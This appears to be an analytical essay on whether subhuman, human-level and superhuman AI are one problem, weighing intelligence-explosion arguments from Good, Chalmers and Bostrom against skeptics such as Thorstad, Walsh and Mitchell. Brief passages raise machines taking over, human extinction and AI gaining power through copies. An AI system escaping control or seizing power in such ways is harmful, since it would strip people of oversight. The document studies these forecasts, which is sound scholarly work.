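# Are Subhuman, Human-Level and Superhuman AI One Problem or Several? Singularity Enthusiasts, Skeptics and Their Forecasts

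## The question and the two camps

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and people who study AI disagree about how much work would remain once a machine could match a capable person. Some think most of the work would be done, and that the same effort, continued by people or by the machines, would lead to superintelligence, perhaps within months. Others think a new problem would begin at that point, so nobody could infer much about the remaining time or effort from success at the human level. Two people can therefore agree on the year machines will match people but disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive.

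### Good's argument

The case for a short passage from human-level to superhuman AI goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," a condition that later writers often omit.

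Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes everyone, without explaining how people would get there from a machine only as clever as a person. He filled that gap with a guess about cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that, if people could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

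Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already estimated the relative cost of the steps in more detail. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that expense would probably buy the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a further small percentage would buy a baby Newton or better. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a baby, only about a million of them in human form. This is weak evidence, since the time natural selection took need not track the cost to an engineer, and his guess of 1978 for the whole process was badly wrong. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below gifted human standards, though he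 bet against it. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion still share his view that the hard part lies well below the human level and that the distance from an ordinary person to a genius is small.

### Grades, loops and takeoff

Machine intelligence can be below human level, human-level, above human level or far above it. Human-level AI does nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person, but writers set the threshold differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common term for AI at roughly this level. One requires a machine to do most economically valuable work. Another requires it to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The strictest requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including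 learning new skills. Two forecasters who both write "AGI by 2030" may therefore mean machines of quite different ability.

*Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, raises a further difficulty. Machines acquire different mental skills at different rates. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them, so it would already look superhuman.

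*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a mind of any kind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest." *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) instead places its highest level of AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, takes superintelligence to mean a system more capable than large human organizations.

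Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. The loop doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware together, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next.

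An intelligence explosion is a sharp speed-up in AI progress caused by this loop. The loop can exist without the explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, warns that even demonstrated gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Much recent modeling of the loop tracks the cost of running AI researchers of human ability. According to Ord, a feedback loop that lowers this cost would yield an enormous workforce, which he calls a labor explosion. The distinction matters for the grades because a labor explosion would not necessarily make any single worker more intelligent.

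Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes many years.

### Three claims inside "it is the same problem"

People who say that human-level AI and superintelligence are one problem may mean any of three things:

- (a) The same method extends. Whatever way of building AI reached one grade will, with refinement or more resources, reach the next.
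- (b) The grades lie on one scale. "More intelligent" means the same thing below, at and above the human level.
- (c) The effort needed for each step does not outgrow the ability to supply it. Steps may get harder, but the researchers, machines and money available for them grow at least as fast.

Good's argument depends on (c) and hardly at all on (a). He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, but declined to guess what principles its successors would devise. If machines come to do research better than people, they can look for the new method themselves. A skeptic who shows that each grade of AI needs a new idea, and so that each step is harder, has evidence against (c), but that alone does not refute the intelligence explosion.

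The reverse combination is just as coherent. Suppose that one training method works for every grade of AI, from subhuman to superhuman, but each grade takes a thousand times the computing power of the one before. Then (a) is true and engineers face one problem throughout, but progress stops when they can't afford the computing power for the next grade.

Writers often build claim (b) into their definitions without noticing. *AI as IA* (2025) observes that they usually explain superintelligence as "more of the same" human intelligence, which assumes a single scale. The scale matters because, as Walsh (2016) shows in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, an exponential rise in some measure of intelligence becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of that measure. Anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence must therefore explain the units. But a person can deny (b) and still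 accept some kind of intelligence explosion. Chalmers restates Good's argument without any general quantity called intelligence. His version needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would rise with it to the extent that they depend on it, and some might hardly improve.

Enthusiasts and skeptics both treat (c) as central. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the explosion thesis, made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The phrase refers to how much further improvement a machine gets when it uses its added ability to improve itself. Walsh describes what happens if the returns are poor. A system that starts at 100 on some scale and gains 50 in its first round of self-improvement, then 25, then 12.5, with each gain half the last, can improve forever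 without passing 200. Whether 200 would amount to superintelligence depends on the scale, which raises (b) again.

Different evidence bears on each claim, so a strong result on one may not affect the others. Experiments in which researchers enlarge a model and keep the training recipe fixed test (a), and the cost of those experiments is relevant to (c). Statistical work on whether one number can summarize a system's results across many tests bears on (b), as does the record of how long game-playing programs took to get from beginner to champion. Growth models set out what (c) requires, and observation of AI companies can show whether AI is speeding up AI research.

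### Enthusiasts and skeptics

In this report, enthusiasts are people who expect an intelligence explosion, and skeptics are people who doubt that one is likely, near or large. "Enthusiast" refers only to the forecast, so an enthusiast may be hopeful or fearful about the outcome. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, reproduced in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction," though he still expected the machines to take over.

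The industry is split in the same way. The company Recursive advertises its work on "safe, self-improving superintelligence." Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because, he said, both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). As forecasters, Coxon and the founders of Recursive belong in the same camp.

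Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate in a similar way, but over the slightly different question of whether AGI will transform society. They also set aside whether the change would be good. They call those who expect the transformation "transformationalists." Strong transformationalists, such as the writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, treat it as inevitable. Weak ones, such as Bostrom, call it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

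The skeptics are a looser group. Philosophers such as John Searle doubted that a machine could have genuine intelligence. The philosopher Margaret Boden thought long-range prediction of this kind was hardly worth attempting. Theodore Modis did make predictions, but he argued that growth under competition follows an S-curve and levels off. Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagreed only about how long the leveling-off would take. Modis's forecasts have missed too. He expected internet use to settle at about 72 percent, but the figure for the United States is now around 92 percent.

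Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute depends on philosophical questions that no scientific proof can answer: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether innovation outpaces bottlenecks. They may be right about whether machines can be intelligent in Searle's sense. But the question about innovation and bottlenecks is close to claim (c), and people can measure parts of it. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. This estimate cannot prove how AI will affect research, but it can change how likely a reasonable person thinks each outcome is.

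Many skeptics accept much more than Searle did. Walsh expected superhuman AI within decades and doubted only the runaway growth. He saw human intelligence as one point on a spectrum, above the cockroach and the mouse, and saw no reason why improvement should suddenly become easy there. He thought we might have to program much of the superhuman machine "painfully ourselves," though he conceded that a tipping point could exist at some other level. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that AI researchers remain divided on whether an explosion is possible and that many reject the idea.

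As of December 2026, AI is superhuman in some fields and uneven across the rest. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have verified the proof. AI systems also found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026, and they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They remain limited on long, complex tasks, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which leaves largely autonomous self-improvement uncertain. People in the field call this unevenness jaggedness, and it makes "human-level" hard to apply to any current system.

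These facts weaken some skeptical arguments more than others. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objected that the explosion hypothesis had gone sixty years without empirical support, and that human teams had conceived, specified and implemented the recent advances in AI. A year later, the point about implementation is out of date. The paper's claim that no system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement has held up better, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* still leaves the compounding of gains across generations to future research. Nor does the Riemann proof refute the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument, which Fisher and Severini report. He wrote in 2024 that where nobody has good information about the right outcome, AI must learn from how people act, and so will not outdo them. Management may be closer to what he had in mind than mathematics, since a computer can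 check a proof.

Dan Williams, who writes the newsletter *Conspicuous Cognition*, has the most useful classification of the remaining positions. One is the "superintelligence perspective," which consists of three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. Williams favors what he calls "responsible AI scepticism," whose adherents accept the direction of each prediction but dispute its speed and scale. They expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on the world to be more gradual. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them.

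He concedes that he knows of no knockdown skeptical argument, and that the strongest ones don't dispute the direction of progress. This narrows the dispute considerably, because a skeptic of this kind grants that machines can pass the human level and that AI will help to build its successors. Such a skeptic expects slower progress mostly because they doubt (c), and uneven progress because they doubt (b). Claim (a) matters less to them than the title question suggests, since even a single method that works at every level could take decades to produce results.

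## The argument that one method leads from human-level to superhuman AI

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Slightly reworded, his argument is that, unless a "defeater" intervenes:

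1. There will be AI before long.
2. AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals. Defeaters are events or motives that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create other such systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count a lack of ability as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial.

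The time limits are loose enough that every premise could be true even if machines took forty years to get from AI to AI++, which would be a slow takeoff. Chalmers thought it would also be reasonable to say "within years," but he didn't build that into the argument. In a symposium on the paper, the economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same result. Chalmers replied in 2012 that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. At that rate, three centuries would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

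Chalmers had two reasons for expecting AI at all. One was that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. By 2012 he put less weight on the argument from evolution. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve only a handful of times in the universe, and that anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live in one of the places where it did, so our own existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily.

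Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Opinion has since moved toward earlier dates. Genewein and colleagues write that human-level AI has gone in ten years from far-fetched speculation to a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organizations. Most of the disagreement is now about premises 2 and 3.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers's case for premise 2 depends on the idea of an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will produce AI+. Those steps follow from the definition, so the open question is whether AI will come from an extendible method.

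Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but people can't get geniuses by doing it better, though genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, has the same limitation. Past a certain point, making an emulation of an ordinary person more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers thought emulation could still help indirectly, because researchers could study the emulated brains, modify them or run them on faster hardware.

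He expected direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. He added that if a non-extendible method comes first, the machines it produces will probably help people find an extendible one.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed a method to extend only far enough to get from AI to AI+, and that premise 3 does not rely on extendible methods. He did not think a single method was likely to go all the way from AI to AI++, and expected machines to find new methods as they became more intelligent.

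Chalmers needs claim (a), that the same method extends, only from the level of an average person to slightly above that of the best person. Above that point he expects the methods to change, as Good did. This matters to whether the grades of AI are one problem, because enthusiasts are often taken to believe claim (a) without that limit.

Walsh doubted even the short extension. Chalmers had written that after producing AI by machine learning, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm," and Walsh asked why anyone should expect that. Progress on learning algorithms had been neither fast nor easy, and many algorithms stop improving at a task however much people adjust them. He also thought that Chalmers had confused the intelligence needed to do a task with the ability to improve one's own intelligence. Neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but this had not led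 them to improve the way neural networks learn, which people had done with difficulty.

The objection weakens premise 2 less than Walsh thought. Chalmers wrote that "we" would improve the algorithm, so no machine has to improve itself at this stage. Walsh also attributed the recent gains largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which extend a method without a better algorithm.

His distinction matters more for premise 3, which requires the machines to do the improving. Nobody would expect a speech recognizer to do research on machine learning. A machine that matched an average person would count as AI in Chalmers's sense, but it might not be able to do that research either, since the average person can't. The loop then could not start until a machine reached the level of a good researcher.

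A skeptic could also hold that human intelligence is at or near the highest level possible. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just there. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued more technically that ordinary computers belong to one mathematical class of machine, and that no machine in that class can create one in a more powerful class, so ordinary AI could never produce AI++. Chalmers replied that if people belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then so do mice, apes and Einstein. That class therefore includes a very wide range of intelligence, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near the top of that range.

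### The proportionality thesis

AI₁ is the first AI+ system, and AI₀ is its creator, whether human or machine. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so it should be better at designing machines. It should therefore be able to build an AI₂ that improves on AI₁ by at least as much as AI₁ improved on AI₀. AI₂ can then build AI₃, and the series continues until it reaches AI++.

Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His formal version works for any ability, such as programming. Let G(x) be how much of the ability a system x has, and let G′(x) be the most that x could build into another system. He assumes that:

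- People can build something better than themselves, so G′(AI₀) is greater than G(AI₀).
- If one system has more of the ability than another, its advantage as a designer is at least as large. In symbols, G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b).

Suppose AI₁ has δ times the ability of AI₀, where δ is more than 1. By the second assumption, the best system AI₁ can build has at least δ times the ability of the best system AI₀ could build. AI₀ built AI₁, so AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ times its own ability. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors, so after n generations AIₙ has at least δⁿ times the ability of AI₀.

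If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, ability is about 2.6 times its starting level after 10 generations and 117 times after 50. Chalmers suggests that a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100, could mark superintelligence. At this rate, ability passes 100 times its starting level in generation 49.

Now suppose that the gains halve each time, much as in Walsh's example: 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Ability then never passes about 1.21 times the start, however many generations there are. Chalmers used almost the same figures to show how his argument might fail. The result is very sensitive to how quickly the gains shrink:

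| Each gain as a share of the one before | Upper limit on ability, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.65 |
| 98% | about 130 |
| 99% | about 17,000 |
| 100% | none |

The thesis doesn't have to be exactly true for the argument to work. If each gain is 98 percent of the one before, machines still reach 100 times the starting ability, although they need about 144 generations instead of 49. But if each gain is only 90 percent of the one before, they never reach three times the starting ability. Nobody can tell which case holds by reflecting on the concept of intelligence, so the conclusion depends on the premise about returns.

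The thesis also gives no dates. Forty-nine generations would take about four years if each took a month, and about a century if each took two years. Chalmers based "soon after" on a separate assumption, that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

He gave some reasons to believe the thesis. He thought that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a further gain of more than 10 percent. Even among people, he wrote, relatively small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. He also didn't think that machines would get stuck at a design that no small change could improve, because a designer can also jump to a quite different one.

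An audience member at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that we may not know how to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the brain's capacity would eventually bring diminishing returns. The cases differ because AI designers can enlarge the "brain." But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's argument convincing.

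### Why the human level should be a threshold

Enthusiasts often say that the human level is special because only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh, who saw nothing special about human intelligence, thought this assumed the conclusion, since we don't know whether people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start an intelligence explosion. He also asked which human level the machine would have to exceed, that of an average person or that of the smartest person ever.

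Chalmers's argument depends on whether a system can build something better than itself. He noted that a system far below the human level overall could in principle start the series of increasingly capable systems if it had this ability. Human beings are the clearest known candidates. The human level also matters in practice because people currently do the research. A machine that matches the best researchers can replace them or add to their number, while a machine well below that level can only assist them.

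The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who treats the first step as obvious. But Walsh, who expected superhuman AI within decades, accepted that people can build AI+ and doubted only what would follow. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, reviewed Walsh's six arguments and reached similar conclusions, except that he thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not. Both accepted that it might or might not happen, and they disagreed about how likely it was.

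### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against the growth that premise 3 requires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He rejected the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

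He pointed out that even exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Many enthusiasts therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

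Thorstad offered five reasons for doubt. The first was the burden of proof, since a claim with a low prior probability needs strong support. A possible reply is that growth has sped up dramatically before. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. These transitions make another speed-up less strange, but two are a small sample, and neither resembled the growth in Bostrom's model.

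Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and cited an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argued that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so machines would face it as much as people do. That seems right, but the example also helps his opponents, because the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout those years as companies added researchers and money. Thorstad thought they could not keep doing so. An enthusiast would answer that AI can supply research labor on a scale that people cannot. Falling productivity alone therefore does not settle claim (c), whether effort can keep up with difficulty.

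Thorstad argues that a process with many parts can go only so fast if one part resists improvement. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. If the nine-tenths become ten times faster, the whole becomes only about 5.3 times faster. This is a serious objection to infinite growth, and to any forecast that jumps from "AI does most of the research" to "research is thousands of times faster." But Thorstad went too far in concluding that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, because in his own example a decade of work would still take only a year.

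Hardware progress also faces limits. Chips overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and by 2022 the best transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom. Hutter agreed that physics rules out a literal infinity, but he thought computers were far enough from the ultimate limits to leave room for an enormous change. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organization Forethought, instead considers whether better software could make AI dramatically more capable without waiting for better chips.

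Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance.

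This is good evidence against anyone who infers an explosion from hardware trends alone. It is weaker against Chalmers, because his thesis is about how intelligence relates to design ability, not hardware. Whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 points of Elo rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited enthusiasts to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. They could name the odds of winning at chess, but they would still have to show that this measure is related to designing better machines.

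### The evidence from Turing

Thorstad's most damaging criticism is of the evidence for the proportionality thesis. He calls the comparison between Turing and an average person the "observational argument" and notes that Chalmers relies heavily on it.

The Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained and few bottlenecks had appeared. Skeptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall later. The comparison also mixes up intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could avoid this problem by speaking only of design ability, but then the example fits even less well, because Turing's machines had little or no design ability and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average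 person was not small.

Chalmers allowed the thesis to cover only certain kinds of system and only as many generations as superintelligence requires, which is 49 in the 10 percent example. Thorstad therefore asks for too much when he demands evidence that high returns will continue indefinitely. Still, one observation from the 1940s is not evidence about 49 generations of machines, so Thorstad is right that the thesis lacks support.

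Bostrom tried to support rapid growth in another way. In his 2014 book he treated the rate of improvement as optimization power, meaning the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, meaning how hard the system is to improve:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

If optimization power rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom reasoned that recalcitrance would fall this way if the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. He thought such doubling was roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in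 software.

Thorstad rejected both parts of this argument. Transistor counts do not measure intelligence, and the effort spent on increasing them had risen steeply, which suggests that chips became harder to improve. This criticism refutes Bostrom's reason for choosing the hyperbolic case, but not the formula itself, which is only a way of organizing the question.

In the published version of his paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) softens his claim slightly, calling the growth assumptions "undersupported" where the 2022 version called them implausible. He also says that his reasons for doubt place a burden on the hypothesis's advocates but do not make it physically impossible. This position is more defensible because his objections to Chalmers and Bostrom show that their evidence is thin, but not that returns will fall fast enough to prevent superintelligence.

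### Thinking faster and thinking better

A machine could outdo people by thinking better or by thinking much faster. Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as separate, and described a "speed explosion" that needs no gain in intelligence. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and human-level machines take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

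Hutter asked whether anyone would experience such a process as an explosion of intelligence. He imagined a society of software minds in a simulated world. If everything in that world sped up equally, the inhabitants would notice nothing. People outside would see the society speed up but would soon be unable to follow it, and its activity might come to look like random noise. Hutter broadly agreed with Chalmers that an explosion was plausible. But he argued that while more computing power guarantees more speed, a gain in intelligence requires something else, which a theory of intelligence would have to specify.

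Chalmers replied in 2012 that the inhabitants would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with, and that better algorithms would make a noticeable difference in kind. He conceded that the boundary is hard to draw. He suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence.

Walsh put the objection more bluntly, adapting Vernor Vinge's idea that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But the effect of speed depends on the starting point. A dog can't play chess at any speed, but a good researcher who worked a thousand times faster would finish a great deal of research. Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, which is roughly 160 million times faster, even before counting the number of people. He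 thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, even if its algorithms were no better than ours.

The example is extreme, but it shows why an enthusiast can concede part of the argument about intelligence and still expect dramatic change. Many fast copies of a human-level researcher would add greatly to the world's research effort. Whether they counted as superintelligence would depend on the definition, but they might under Genewein and colleagues' standard, which compares a machine with large organizations. They would also face bottlenecks that thought alone cannot remove, such as experiments that take a fixed time.

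### The weak and strong hypotheses

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson of Forethought replied to Thorstad and other recent critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote when announcing the paper that the singularity hypothesis has more good arguments for it, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

In defending the hypothesis, they separate a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the case for the weak version is considerably more forceful, that the objections to it are much less compelling, and that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety. In an earlier paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe the hypothesis in less demanding terms, as the claim that human-level AI will unlock rapid further progress, ending in systems far more capable than any human.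 That description doesn't mention hyperbolic growth or a thousandfold increase. They also point out that AI systems might gain power through their numbers, because software is easy to copy, so a modest advance beyond the human level could still be dangerous.

Thorstad's argument allows for this kind of reply. He was disputing growth over many orders of magnitude, and he wrote in 2022 that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. But the weak hypothesis does not support premise 3 as Chalmers stated it, because a machine somewhat better than the best people is AI+, which falls far short of AI++. Someone who defends only the weak hypothesis keeps much of the practical concern but gives up the conclusion that there will be AI++.

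Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. The argument depends partly on how much research extra copies of an AI would add. Copies of an excellent researcher would share her blind spots, so a thousand of them might achieve less than a thousand different people. But copies can retrain and specialize, while a company that hires a thousand more people has to accept less talented candidates.

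Premises 1 and 2 survive these objections fairly well. A skeptic who rejects premise 2 has to believe that progress will stall somewhere between an average person and the best one, and Walsh, for one, did not believe that. Premise 3 survives only as the conditional claim that machines will reach AI++ if the proportionality thesis, or something very close to it, holds for several dozen generations. Chalmers came close to saying this in 2012, when he wrote that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the thesis. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument for AI++ and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it.

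## Arguments that the grades differ in kind

Chalmers and Thorstad disagreed about how fast machines could get from one level of intelligence to the next, but both assumed, for the sake of argument, that the levels lie on one scale. Other writers reject that assumption. Some think the methods behind today's limited machines will never come close to producing human intelligence, however long people pursue them. Others think "more intelligent than a person" is too confused an idea to use in forecasts.

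### The first-step fallacy

In 1966 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained about AI researchers who got a computer to do something new, even badly, and assumed that only technical work remained before it could do it well. He thought that getting a computer to do something badly was easy compared with getting it from there to doing it well.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up Bar-Hillel's name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy, but went further: he thought the early programs might not be on the way to intelligence at all. One of his examples was STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in the 1960s to solve algebra problems in restricted English. STUDENT turned sentences into equations, and it worked only if the problem used the same phrase for the same quantity throughout. Bobrow called it a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. Dreyfus asked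 why anyone should expect more steps of that kind to reach that goal, and pointed out that years later nobody had taken them. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that a monkey up a tree had started on the journey to the moon.

Bar-Hillel's complaint bears on claim (c), because it implies that the remaining effort is larger than it looks. Dreyfus's complaint bears on claim (a), that the same method extends.

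Dreyfus was right about STUDENT. Computers now converse in ordinary language using neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, which owe little to Bobrow's equations. He was less successful in arguing that no programming technique then conceivable could cope with everyday language, although he left open the possibility that a complex enough neural network could learn. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) had already accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

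An early success is still evidence that a method can reach human-level AI, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often dead ends produce early successes too. Suppose that one method in ten can reach human-level AI, and that 90 percent of those methods show some early success. If 60 percent of the dead ends also show it, an early success raises the chance that a method is good from 10 percent to only about 14 percent. If only 10 percent of the dead ends show it, the chance rises to 50 percent. Climbing a tree is no evidence that a monkey can reach the moon, because any monkey can climb a tree. A program that does one narrow task is only slightly stronger evidence about human-level AI. A system that handles many tasks it wasn't built for is stronger evidence, because dead-end methods have rarely produced one.

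### Mitchell's denial of a continuum

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed the first-step fallacy first among four common errors about AI. She described it as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Journalists and companies had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thought the unexpected obstacle was common sense. By this she meant the basic knowledge that infants have about space, time, causes, objects and other agents, along with the ability to form abstractions and analogies. She also doubted that engineers could separate a "pure" intelligence from the body and the emotions, which she thought were closely tied to human reasoning.

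Commenting on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021) partly agreed. He thought people underestimated the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little data. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning, the ability to learn a new task from a handful of examples.

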